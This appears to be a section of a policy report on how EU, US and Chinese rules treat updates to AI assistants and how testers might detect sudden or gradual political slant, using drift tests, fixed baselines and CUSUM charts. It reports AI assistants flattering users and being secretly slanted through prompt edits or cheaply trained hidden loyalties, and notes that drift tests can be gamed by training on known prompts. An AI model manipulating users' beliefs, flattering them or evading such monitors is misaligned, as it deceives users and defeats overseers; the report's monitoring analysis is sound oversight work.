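| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Applies to X; ChatGPT must comply by January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same models as SB 53 | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
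| US federal framework | The most capable models, before release | Voluntary; the government had not published its terms by early November |
| China's rules on generative AI | Services open to the public | In force since August 2023 |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on companies whose models have "systemic risk", a category intended for the most advanced models. A model falls into this category by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. These companies must assess and reduce their models' risks for as long as the models are in use, and report serious incidents.

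Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whatever the original developer does after the main training run begins is part of the same model's life. OpenAI therefore stays responsible for every update to ChatGPT's model, however small, but an update doesn't automatically count as a new model that needs a fresh assessment. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. As Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out, this test doesn't apply to developers updating their own models. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

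The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, is more detailed than the EU AI Act. Signing it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), also from the Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed.

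Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In the report, the signatory describes how it intends the model to behave, including which principles take priority and which topics the model should refuse, and provides the system prompt. If Grok started giving odd answers about South Africa, an official could compare the current prompt with the one xAI had submitted.

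The company must update this report if it has reason to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the model's risks are acceptable. One of the Code's examples is further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or behavioural tendencies. If a deliberate change triggers the update, the company must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so. The company must also produce a new report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's behaviour has not changed.

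The company decides whether a change is material, and it can judge this only for behaviour it has measured. The AI Office normally gets an updated report within five business days, but the public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Every signatory to the Code must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, losing control of a model, and harmful manipulation. The last is the closest to political slant. It covers "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in large populations, particularly where people can't reasonably detect it. A secret instruction to favour one party would fit this description fairly well, though an accidental slant would fit less well because nobody would have planned it. Companies must also consider other possible risks, and the Code's examples include risks to democratic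 processes and public mental health, so a cautious company has grounds to test for an accidental slant.

The Code could also make outside testing easier. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. However, the company sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so a researcher it rejects would still be bound by its ordinary terms of use.

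### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to services rather than models, which could make it better suited to changes in an assistant's prompt, filters or search. Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks, which include harm to public debate and elections, at least once a year and before introducing "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. According to the European Commission, an independent organisation must also audit each service every year.

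On 31 August 2026 the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under the Act's stricter rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Lawyers had debated whether a chatbot that writes its own answers counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it does, because the law should look at what the service does for its users.

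*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the decision's new duties apply only to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. The Act may therefore cover a slanted answer only if ChatGPT searched the web before writing it. New weights would affect answers written with or without a search, so an assessment of the search function might reveal a wider problem. But OpenAI would not have to assess a change that affected only ordinary chat.

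Grok's public replies have been covered for longer, because X has counted as a very large platform since 2023. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's functions before deploying them. It did so after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, not because of Grok's politics.

### State and federal rules in the United States

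California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must instead explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a report.

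The report itself would seldom reveal a slant. It lists basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

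SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include unauthorised changes to a model's weights, but only if the changes lead to death or bodily injury. If an intruder made a model slant every answer about an election, the change would not meet that condition. A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a small sum for the companies involved.

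An older California law has a broader trigger. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), it applies each time developers make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification to one, available to Californians. The law has no minimum for computing power, but it only requires developers to publish a description of the training data. After an update like the one to GPT-4o, readers might have learned from this description that OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up ratings, but not that the ratings had made the model flatter people.

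New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also focuses on catastrophic harm, so it is unlikely to catch a slant that SB 53 misses.

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not release details of the framework. The public therefore can't tell whether it applies to updates of models already in use, or whether officials test for political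 slant.

### China's filing rules

China's rules come closest to regulating what an assistant says about politics. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, and must file details of its algorithms with the internet regulator. If those details change, the company must update the filing within ten working days. A recommended national standard, in effect since November 2025, also calls for a new safety assessment after any important update to the model.

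The assessment includes questions about banned political content, and the measures require services to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese companies therefore have a political test to repeat after an update, while the European and American rules don't provide one. But the test measures whether answers stay within official limits, so a model that drifted towards the government's view would pass, and one that became more balanced might fail.

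### Agreeing changes in advance

Since December 2022, US rules have allowed the maker of a medical device, including medical software, to submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application, though a significant change outside the plan still needs one.

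For example, a company might sell software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals and release the new version at once, provided that version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans.

An AI company could make a similar agreement, for example one that lets it adjust its assistant's personality as long as the assistant sides with users who are clearly wrong in no more than 5% of test conversations. The flattering version of GPT-4o would probably have failed such a test. OpenAI would have had to run the test, because the plan would have specified it before anyone had a promising new model to defend.

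Political answers are harder to handle in this way. Doctors can establish whether a patient had a stroke, but no comparable fact settles how an assistant should describe a wealth tax. A plan could instead limit how far the assistant's answers shift, for example to three points in either direction on an agreed set of questions. This would avoid the need to define neutrality, but it would preserve whatever slant the assistant already had. A plan for an assistant would also leave much more untested, because stroke software does one job while an assistant answers questions on almost any subject.

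### Three changes under today's rules

The EU's duties for AI models began in August 2025, after the GPT-4o update and the Grok incidents. The table shows what would probably happen if a company made the same changes now, assuming that the Digital Services Act's duties for ChatGPT had also begun. Its entries are interpretations of the legal texts, and no court has ruled on comparable cases.

| | GPT-4o's flattering update | A one-line edit to Grok's prompt | ChatGPT's goblin metaphors |
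|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assessment before release only if OpenAI thought the change undermined its safety case | The same test for xAI | Probably nothing |
| Digital Services Act | Assessment before release only if the new model counted as a critical new function of search | Part of X's yearly assessment, but probably no assessment before the edit | Probably nothing |
| California's SB 53 | A report if OpenAI considered the model substantially modified | Probably nothing, as the model itself would be the same | A report on each new frontier model, with no need to mention the habit |

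The GPT-4o update was a deliberate change through post-training, the kind of change the Code is meant to cover. But OpenAI had expected users to find it subtle, and none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so it would probably have concluded in good faith that it didn't need a new assessment. Once it recognised the problem, it would have had a reason to update its Model Report, but it had begun withdrawing the change within a day.

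The Code's rules on serious incidents might have applied later. A signatory must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's mental health within 15 days. The AI Office would then have learned about some of the worst conversations with ChatGPT, but only after the harm and one case at a time. None of these rules clearly requires a company to tell users that they received faulty advice.

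If an employee edited Grok's prompt without permission, as xAI said happened in May 2025, no rule about assessing changes in advance could have helped, because the company didn't know there was a change to assess. X's yearly risk assessment under the Digital Services Act might do more good if it examined who can edit the prompt and whether anyone has to approve the edits.

The New York Times found that xAI's approved edits also changed Grok's answers. The Code is unclear about whether such edits count as changes to the model. Its safety chapter covers models, not the systems built around them, yet it requires companies to include the system prompt in the Model Report and to monitor models inside their own products. xAI could argue that adding a line to the reply bot's prompt leaves the model unchanged, while an official could answer that users encountered a model with different propensities.

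The goblin metaphors would have passed through all three sets of rules, which is reasonable for a harmless habit. But an equally slow political drift would pass through in much the same way, because no single release would contain a deliberate change that anyone thought important. The six-monthly Model Report might record the drift, but only if someone at the company had already decided to measure it.

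### Why thresholds for computing power and catastrophe miss slant

Computing power is a convenient way to decide which companies a law covers, because developers can estimate it before training starts. It says little about how much an update will change a model's opinions. A common approximation for training is:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model's weights. Suppose an outside company wants to slant a model with 100 billion parameters, whose original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It uses 60,000 invented conversations, as many as Lamerton and Roger used to train a hidden loyalty into smaller models, and each is 1,000 tokens long. That makes 60 million tokens:

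6 × 10¹¹ × (6 × 10⁷ / 1) = 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, counting 6 × 100 billion as 6 × 10¹¹

A third of the original training would be 10²⁵ operations, nearly 280,000 times as many as this training used. The company could repeat it thousands of times without becoming the model's provider under the EU's guidance. Changing a system prompt involves no training, so it doesn't count toward the one-third threshold.

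Definitions of catastrophe exclude slant for a different reason. SB 53's definition requires a single incident with many casualties or great financial loss. A slanted update might shift a small share of opinions among millions of people without injuring anyone, damaging property or doing harm at any particular moment. Even if it changed the result of a referendum, the harm would not fit the definition.

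Legislators set these limits because they wanted to prevent disasters without burdening small companies. A law that covered every change of tone would also have been much harder to pass and enforce. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier" models and developers every year, starting by 1 January 2027. This review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

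### Triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each leading to a different duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the model's documentation |
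| Component | Any change to the system prompt, filters, search, routing, tools or certain other parts | Record and disclose the change by a deadline |

The component trigger would most clearly affect the Grok cases. xAI would have had to disclose every edit to the prompt, whether or not anyone considered it important. Someone who edited the prompt without permission would be unlikely to report it, so the software would need to record edits automatically. It would also need to record the full text the bot received, to detect old instructions returning by accident, as xAI says happened in July 2025.

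A drift test would probably have caught GPT-4o's flattery if it had included prompts in which people asked for advice or showed off bad ideas. The flattery changed so many answers that even a modest set of prompts should have been enough.

The goblin metaphors would have been much harder to catch early. Suppose the share of answers containing "goblin" rose from one in 10,000 to 2.75 in 10,000, the same 175% increase that OpenAI found in November 2025. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of answers needed from each version is about:

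7.85 × 2 × 0.0001875 / 0.000175² ≈ 96,000

The company would also have to know to count goblins. A more general measure, such as comparing the overall meaning of answers, wouldn't need a list of words, but a rare metaphor would barely change the result. Political drift could fall anywhere between these two cases, depending on how many answers it affected and whether the prompts covered the right subjects.

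Abraham and Bucknall leave regulators to set the thresholds, and a five-point limit would produce a very different law from a half-point limit. The proposal is aimed at models that companies run on their own servers. Anyone can modify a downloaded open model, and the original developer may never know.

### The costs of compulsory notice

The strongest practical objection to these rules is that paperwork could delay repairs such as OpenAI's overnight edit to ChatGPT's prompt. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every change, but a much weaker one against requiring notices. A company can write in a few minutes that it has edited a prompt to reduce flattery, and a law could let it file that notice a day or two after the edit. The law could also require a notice but no new assessment when a company returns to a version it has already assessed.

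Notices could also become too frequent to be useful. A company that changes a component of each of its four products five times a week would publish 4 × 5 × 52 = 1,040 notices a year, and hardly any users would read them. But researchers and reporters would find a searchable, dated log useful. Cen's team and Vasilyev could at least have used one to check what the companies had altered on the days when answers shifted without explanation. Companies could reserve in-app messages for changes that tests show users are likely to encounter.

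A detailed log also creates a security risk, because people who want to get around a filter can read exactly how the company changed it. SB 53 addresses a similar problem in safety reports by letting companies remove sensitive details. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Companies could likewise publish the date of each change and the component affected, and make the details available only to a regulator.

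Companies that know the prompts in a drift test may also pass it by training the model to answer those prompts as before while its other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, but accept that neither would stop the problem entirely. They also want legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest, which most of the companies' terms could discourage.

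A reporting rule that compares each version only with the previous one can also miss gradual change. If a company must report any shift of five points or more, three updates of four points each in the same direction would move its model's answers by 12 points without a report. Comparing every version with a fixed baseline would catch this if the company kept the baseline version or a large enough sample of its answers.

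State influence is the most serious worry. A government that tests assistants for slant has to choose the questions and decide which answers are acceptable, and companies that fear fines or want contracts will have a reason to comply. China's rules openly dictate which answers are acceptable. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". The order applied to government purchases, but running one model is cheaper than running two, so a company might change its public assistant to meet the standard too. A single update would then apply the government's idea of neutrality to every user.

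Even experts without political instructions have to make contested choices. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that researchers, journalists and officials built a consensus over years that disinformation was a "systemic risk", rather than finding this in a plain reading of the law. Meanwhile, scientists still disagreed about how much disinformation affects people's political views. A list of "slanted" answers would come out of a similar process, and people who had no part in it would have some reason to distrust the list.

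These dangers are much greater for a duty to be neutral than for a duty to disclose. An official who checks a change log only has to establish whether an entry is complete and on time. Drift reports need more judgement because someone has to write the prompts. But companies could report results on several sets of prompts from organisations with different politics, without having to call any shift good or bad. A law that only required disclosure would still let a company slant its assistant, as newspapers may slant their coverage, but the company would have to do it publicly.

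Log entries would need to be specific. A company that had told its assistant to distrust the news media could truthfully record "changes to how the assistant uses sources", and readers would learn little. For system prompts, where the text is short and outsiders can test its effect, the log should include the exact words before and after the edit.

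## Sudden and gradual slant compared

A company could slant an assistant all at once or through a series of small changes. Documented faults in assistants give some idea of how long each kind of slant might last, although most of those faults were not political.

| Change | Users or requests affected | Time to notice | Time to reverse | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 (new weights) | Everyone on ChatGPT's default model | One day for users, two for OpenAI | About a day | Users, and some testers before release |
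| Grok and critics of Musk and Trump, February 2025 (prompt edit) | Grok users who asked about misinformation | About a week at most | xAI gave no times | Users |
| Grok and South Africa, May 2025 (prompt edit) | People who tagged Grok on X | Hours | Hours | Users and reporters |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 (old instructions revived) | People who tagged Grok on X | Overnight | At least three hours | Users and xAI staff |
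| Claude's server faults, August 2025 | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in an hour | About three weeks | More than 12 days for the slowest fix | Users |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 (settings, a software fault and a prompt edit) | Claude Code users, some only in certain sessions | Days to weeks | 4 to 34 days after each change went live | Users |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden limit, June 2026 (safeguard) | Fewer than 0.1% of organisations | One day | About a day | Readers of Anthropic's documentation |
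| ChatGPT's goblin metaphors, 2025 to 2026 (training) | Mostly people who chose the Nerdy personality | First measured in November 2025, soon after GPT-5.1's launch; linked to Nerdy around March 2026 | Incomplete in late April 2026 | Users and an OpenAI researcher |

People noticed the crude changes to ChatGPT and to Grok's replies on X within about two days. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that, during the July incident, a statement on Grok's account thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping xAI find the problem quickly. People took longer to notice Claude's partial faults. OpenAI measured the goblin metaphors soon after GPT-5.1 came out but needed about four more months to link them to one personality, and the metaphors became more common in the meantime. No row in the table shows a gradual political slant, so we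 have to infer its likely course from what tests can detect and what experiments have measured.

### Comparing with the last release or the first

Someone who tests every release has to decide each time whether the model has changed, a problem statisticians call sequential change detection. Snel et al. (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, describe the aim as declaring a change as fast as possible while rarely "crying wolf". A more sensitive monitor detects real changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that companies need such monitors after release as well as tests before it, and that an alarm could lead to an audit, a human review or the suspension of a feature.

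Suppose half of an assistant's answers on a disputed subject favour one side, and each of ten releases raises that share by half a percentage point. A tester collects 9,800 answers from every release, enough to detect a two-point shift 80% of the time. The difference between two such samples varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.71 points, so a single half-point increase is hard to distinguish from chance.

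| Release | Shift from the original | Chance of a flag when compared with the previous release | Chance of a flag when compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 1 point | 11% | 29% |
| 4 | 2 points | 11% | 80% |
| 6 | 3 points | 11% | 99% |
| 10 | 5 points | 11% | Almost 100% |

The test would flag 5% of releases even if nothing had changed, so a rate of 11% is hard to tell from false alarms. A tester who compared each release with the previous one might eventually get an alarm, but would sensibly repeat the test before accusing anyone, and the repeat would raise no alarm 89% of the time.

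Comparing each release with the original requires no extra answers per release, as long as the tester keeps the first set as a fixed baseline. A larger baseline also helps, because any error in it affects every later comparison. Collecting four times as many baseline answers, which has to be done only once, raises the chance of flagging the third release from 56% to 76%.

Some monitors for changes of any kind have no fixed baseline. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability monitor compared each day's results only with the previous day's, which suits a search for abrupt changes. Their border-input method, however, first records a reference for later checks.

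### Adding up small shifts

Even with a fixed baseline, a tester who judges each release separately wastes information. Three releases in a row that lean slightly the same way are stronger evidence than any one of them. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, combines that evidence in a running total:

New total = max(0, old total + shift from baseline − allowance)

The allowance is a small amount that the tester subtracts each time so that chance variation doesn't build up. The tester raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen limit. *Debate*, an article about monitoring surgeons, describes a version in which each death raises the total and each survival lowers it, adjusted for how ill the patient was. The total never falls below zero, so a surgeon's long run of good results can't delay the discovery of a later decline.

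Suppose the assistant's chart has an allowance of 0.25 points and a limit of 2.5. Ignoring chance variation, the total after the first release is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The second release adds 0.75, the third 1.25 and the fourth 1.75, which brings the total to 4 and sets off the alarm. With chance variation, the chart has about a 40% chance of an alarm by the third release and more than a 90% chance by the fourth. If nothing had changed, it would give a false alarm about once in several hundred releases. These figures assume that the tester knows the baseline precisely and uses the chart to detect a shift in one direction, with a second chart for the other direction.

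Ordinary control charts, which judge each measurement by itself, work well for sudden changes. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that they quickly detect a large shift. SAS's *XCHART Statement* quotes a 1976 result that a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart designed to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation does so about four times as fast as an ordinary chart. A company worried about both sudden and gradual slant could run both charts on the same answers.

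English hospitals have used CUSUM charts on a large scale since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes monthly alerts covering 122 diagnoses and procedures. Early alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which exposed severe failings in emergency care. But deaths are much easier to count than slanted answers. If an assistant gradually stops mentioning one side's best argument and the tester scores only open endorsements, the CUSUM total will stay near zero.

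### Why baselines age

A fixed baseline becomes less useful as the world changes. An assistant might say in January that a proposed tax cut would probably increase the deficit. If the government passes the cut and publishes new figures in June, a good assistant should answer differently, but the test would record a shift. Norms also change. A view that few experts held when the tester wrote the questions may have become respectable, and a once-neutral term may have become a partisan label.

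*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows that monitoring against a fixed baseline flags legitimate change, while monitoring against an updating baseline misses slow change, even with a CUSUM, because the baseline adjusts to it.

Testers can reduce the problem by including some questions whose answers should not depend on the news, such as requests for the main arguments for and against a wealth tax. They can also compare rival assistants. If several companies' models shift in the same week that a law passes, the law is the more likely cause, whereas a shift in only one model deserves a closer look. But models trained on similar data could also drift together.

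When questions go out of date, the tester can replace a few at a time and ask the same release both the old and new ones. The accumulated shift should carry over, so if a model has moved three points on the old questions, the new series should start at three. A tester who reset the series to zero every year would never record a shift of more than three points, even if the model moved three points every year. Somebody still has to decide which shifts the news justifies, and publishing the reasons would let others dispute them.

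### Which would expose people to more slant

A sudden shift of ten points that lasts three days produces 10 × 3 = 30 point-days of exposure per user. A steady climb from zero to five points over 150 days averages 2.5 points and produces 2.5 × 150 = 375 point-days, more than 12 times as much. The comparison assumes both shifts affect the same people and the same share of their conversations.

Total exposure from the gradual slant passes that from the sudden one on day 43, when the gradual slant has reached only 1.4 points. It reaches two points on day 60, and a tester with a fixed baseline and 9,800 answers would probably detect it around then. Stopping it that day would prevent most of the exposure, but users would already have had 60 point-days, twice as much as from the sudden shift.

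Point-days are a crude measure, since people may ignore a slight slant and respond to a strong one. But even if influence grows with the square of the shift, so that ten points count a hundred times as much as one, the gradual slant has the larger total, at 1,250 compared with 300 for the sudden slant.

Forgetting narrows the gap too. In the pilot study by Velez and colleagues, the effect of a slanted chatbot fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks, which implies a half-life of about four weeks. If each day's exposure faded at that rate, about 150 of the gradual slant's 375 point-days would remain on day 150. A three-day slant that ended on the same day would leave about 29. The gradual slant would still have about five times the effect if small exposures add up. In an eight-week experiment, the team found no clear sign that they do, so the true ratio could be much smaller.

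### Slant before a vote or during a crisis

The best argument for worrying more about sudden slant than gradual slant is that people vote on a fixed date. If an update slants the assistant just before an election, people who have already voted can't vote again once it is corrected.

The update that made GPT-4o flatter users reached everyone on a Friday, and paying users still had it on Tuesday morning. Americans vote on a Tuesday, so a slanted update on the same schedule would have been live during the last weekend of a campaign and part of polling day. Grok kept making its July posts for 16 hours, which is longer than most polling stations stay open.

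Recent exposure may also have a larger effect. About a quarter of the people who completed Velez's final survey had a conversation in the previous 24 hours that offered an opening to bring up basic income. Among them, the hidden slant shifted opinions by 0.099 standard deviations, compared with 0.059 for those with an opening in the previous week and 0.034 for everyone. This is weak evidence, because the researchers chose these time windows after the experiment, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others. Early voting would reduce the effect of a last-minute slant, because some people would already have voted.

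However, someone who plans ahead for an election doesn't have to choose a sudden slant. A gradual slant that begins 150 days before the vote reaches five points on polling day and by then has had five months to influence people. A sudden slant has the advantage when there is no time to prepare or when tests would detect a gradual one within those five months.

Someone could time a sudden slant to an unexpected crisis, but not a gradual one. During a bank run, a disputed election result or the first hours of a war, people make decisions they can't easily reverse, and they may consult an assistant because the news is confused. If the assistant tells them for even one afternoon that a sound bank is about to fail, their withdrawals could help cause the failure. Companies therefore have a good reason to delay optional updates around elections and emergencies, while keeping a fast way to make urgent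 corrections.

### Whether a gradual slant could last

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that any organisation with a cheaper or more popular model could influence people "imperceptibly". Readers usually know which way a newspaper leans and can choose another, but many users of an assistant may not know its reputation or may pick the cheapest one anyway. On this view, wealthy people could fund models as political investments, just as they have bought newspapers.

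Velez's team reached a more reassuring conclusion. The hidden slant they tested had about the same effect as campaign advertisements have on how people rate candidates, an effect political scientists consider small. The researchers argue that to have a larger effect, a company would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and that either would make the slant easier to detect. Their experiment used one restrained instruction for eight weeks, so it provides little evidence about a slant that a company strengthens over several years or builds into the model's training.

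A gradual slant would have to survive retraining, since each round could weaken or reverse the effects of earlier ones. At GPT-4o's pace of five major updates in about a year, ten half-point steps would take about two years instead of 150 days, unless the company also used prompt edits. If every step were equally likely to go either way, the model would typically end up about 1.6 points from its starting point, and all ten steps would go in the same direction about once in 500 tries. An accidental slant therefore needs a persistent cause, such as a reward that keeps favouring one kind of answer. ChatGPT's goblin metaphors had such a cause, and they outlasted the personality that had encouraged them.

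A deliberate, gradual slant has to survive staff turnover. Over two years, engineers change jobs and managers reorganise teams. New staff must be told about the plan, which gives more people a chance to expose it, or they may undo it while fixing something else. An open company policy or a widely shared assumption among staff would survive turnover more easily, because nobody would have to keep it secret.

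Competition from rival assistants is a weaker obstacle to slant than it seems. In Velez's experiment, people with the slanted assistant said they were less inclined to keep using it, by 0.113 standard deviations. Yet during the eight weeks they trusted it about as much as the control group trusted theirs, and sent about as many messages. Users who like the slant have no reason to leave, and those with years of saved conversations might be even slower to do so.

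Competition may discourage blatant slant more than subtle slant. The team replayed the opening messages of conversations from the experiment with an instruction to persuade openly, then scored the replies using a model that predicts user preferences. The restrained replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones. A company that trains its assistant on user approval might therefore unintentionally remove a blatant slant but leave a subtle one.

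### The cases nobody knows about

The known incidents are a poor sample of all the changes companies have made. If companies introduced ten sudden slants and ten gradual ones, and outsiders caught nine of the sudden ones and one of the gradual ones, sudden slant would look nine times as common in the public record. The one gradual slant they caught would probably be cruder than the nine they missed, so the time it took them to notice it would be too short to represent the others.

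Uneven disclosure also distorts the record. Outsiders learned of Fable 5's hidden limit because Anthropic published it, and much of what they know about Claude's other faults comes from the company's postmortems. A company that investigates its mistakes and describes them in detail can look less reliable than one that says nothing. Abraham and Bucknall found that at most four of nine companies documented changes in behaviour version by version. They suggest comparing the number of changes to a deployed system with the number of behavioural updates its maker documents. This comparison would require continuous monitoring.

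Two monitoring groups could estimate how many changes both had missed. If one group found 20 changes, the other found 15, and five appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be:

20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the groups would have found 30, so about 30 would remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the groups work independently and that all changes are equally easy to find. Crude changes are easier to find, so both groups would tend to find the same ones, and the estimate would be too low.

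None of this proves that undiscovered political slants exist. The rightward drift that Nogueira and colleagues measured and the unexplained jumps in the 2024 election study could be examples, but both may have benign causes.

Planting a slant in an experiment avoids the selection problem, because the researchers know the slant is there whether or not anyone notices it. In Velez's experiment, eight weeks of hidden persuasion raised users' ratings of bias only slightly. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, so ordinary users would probably notice even less.
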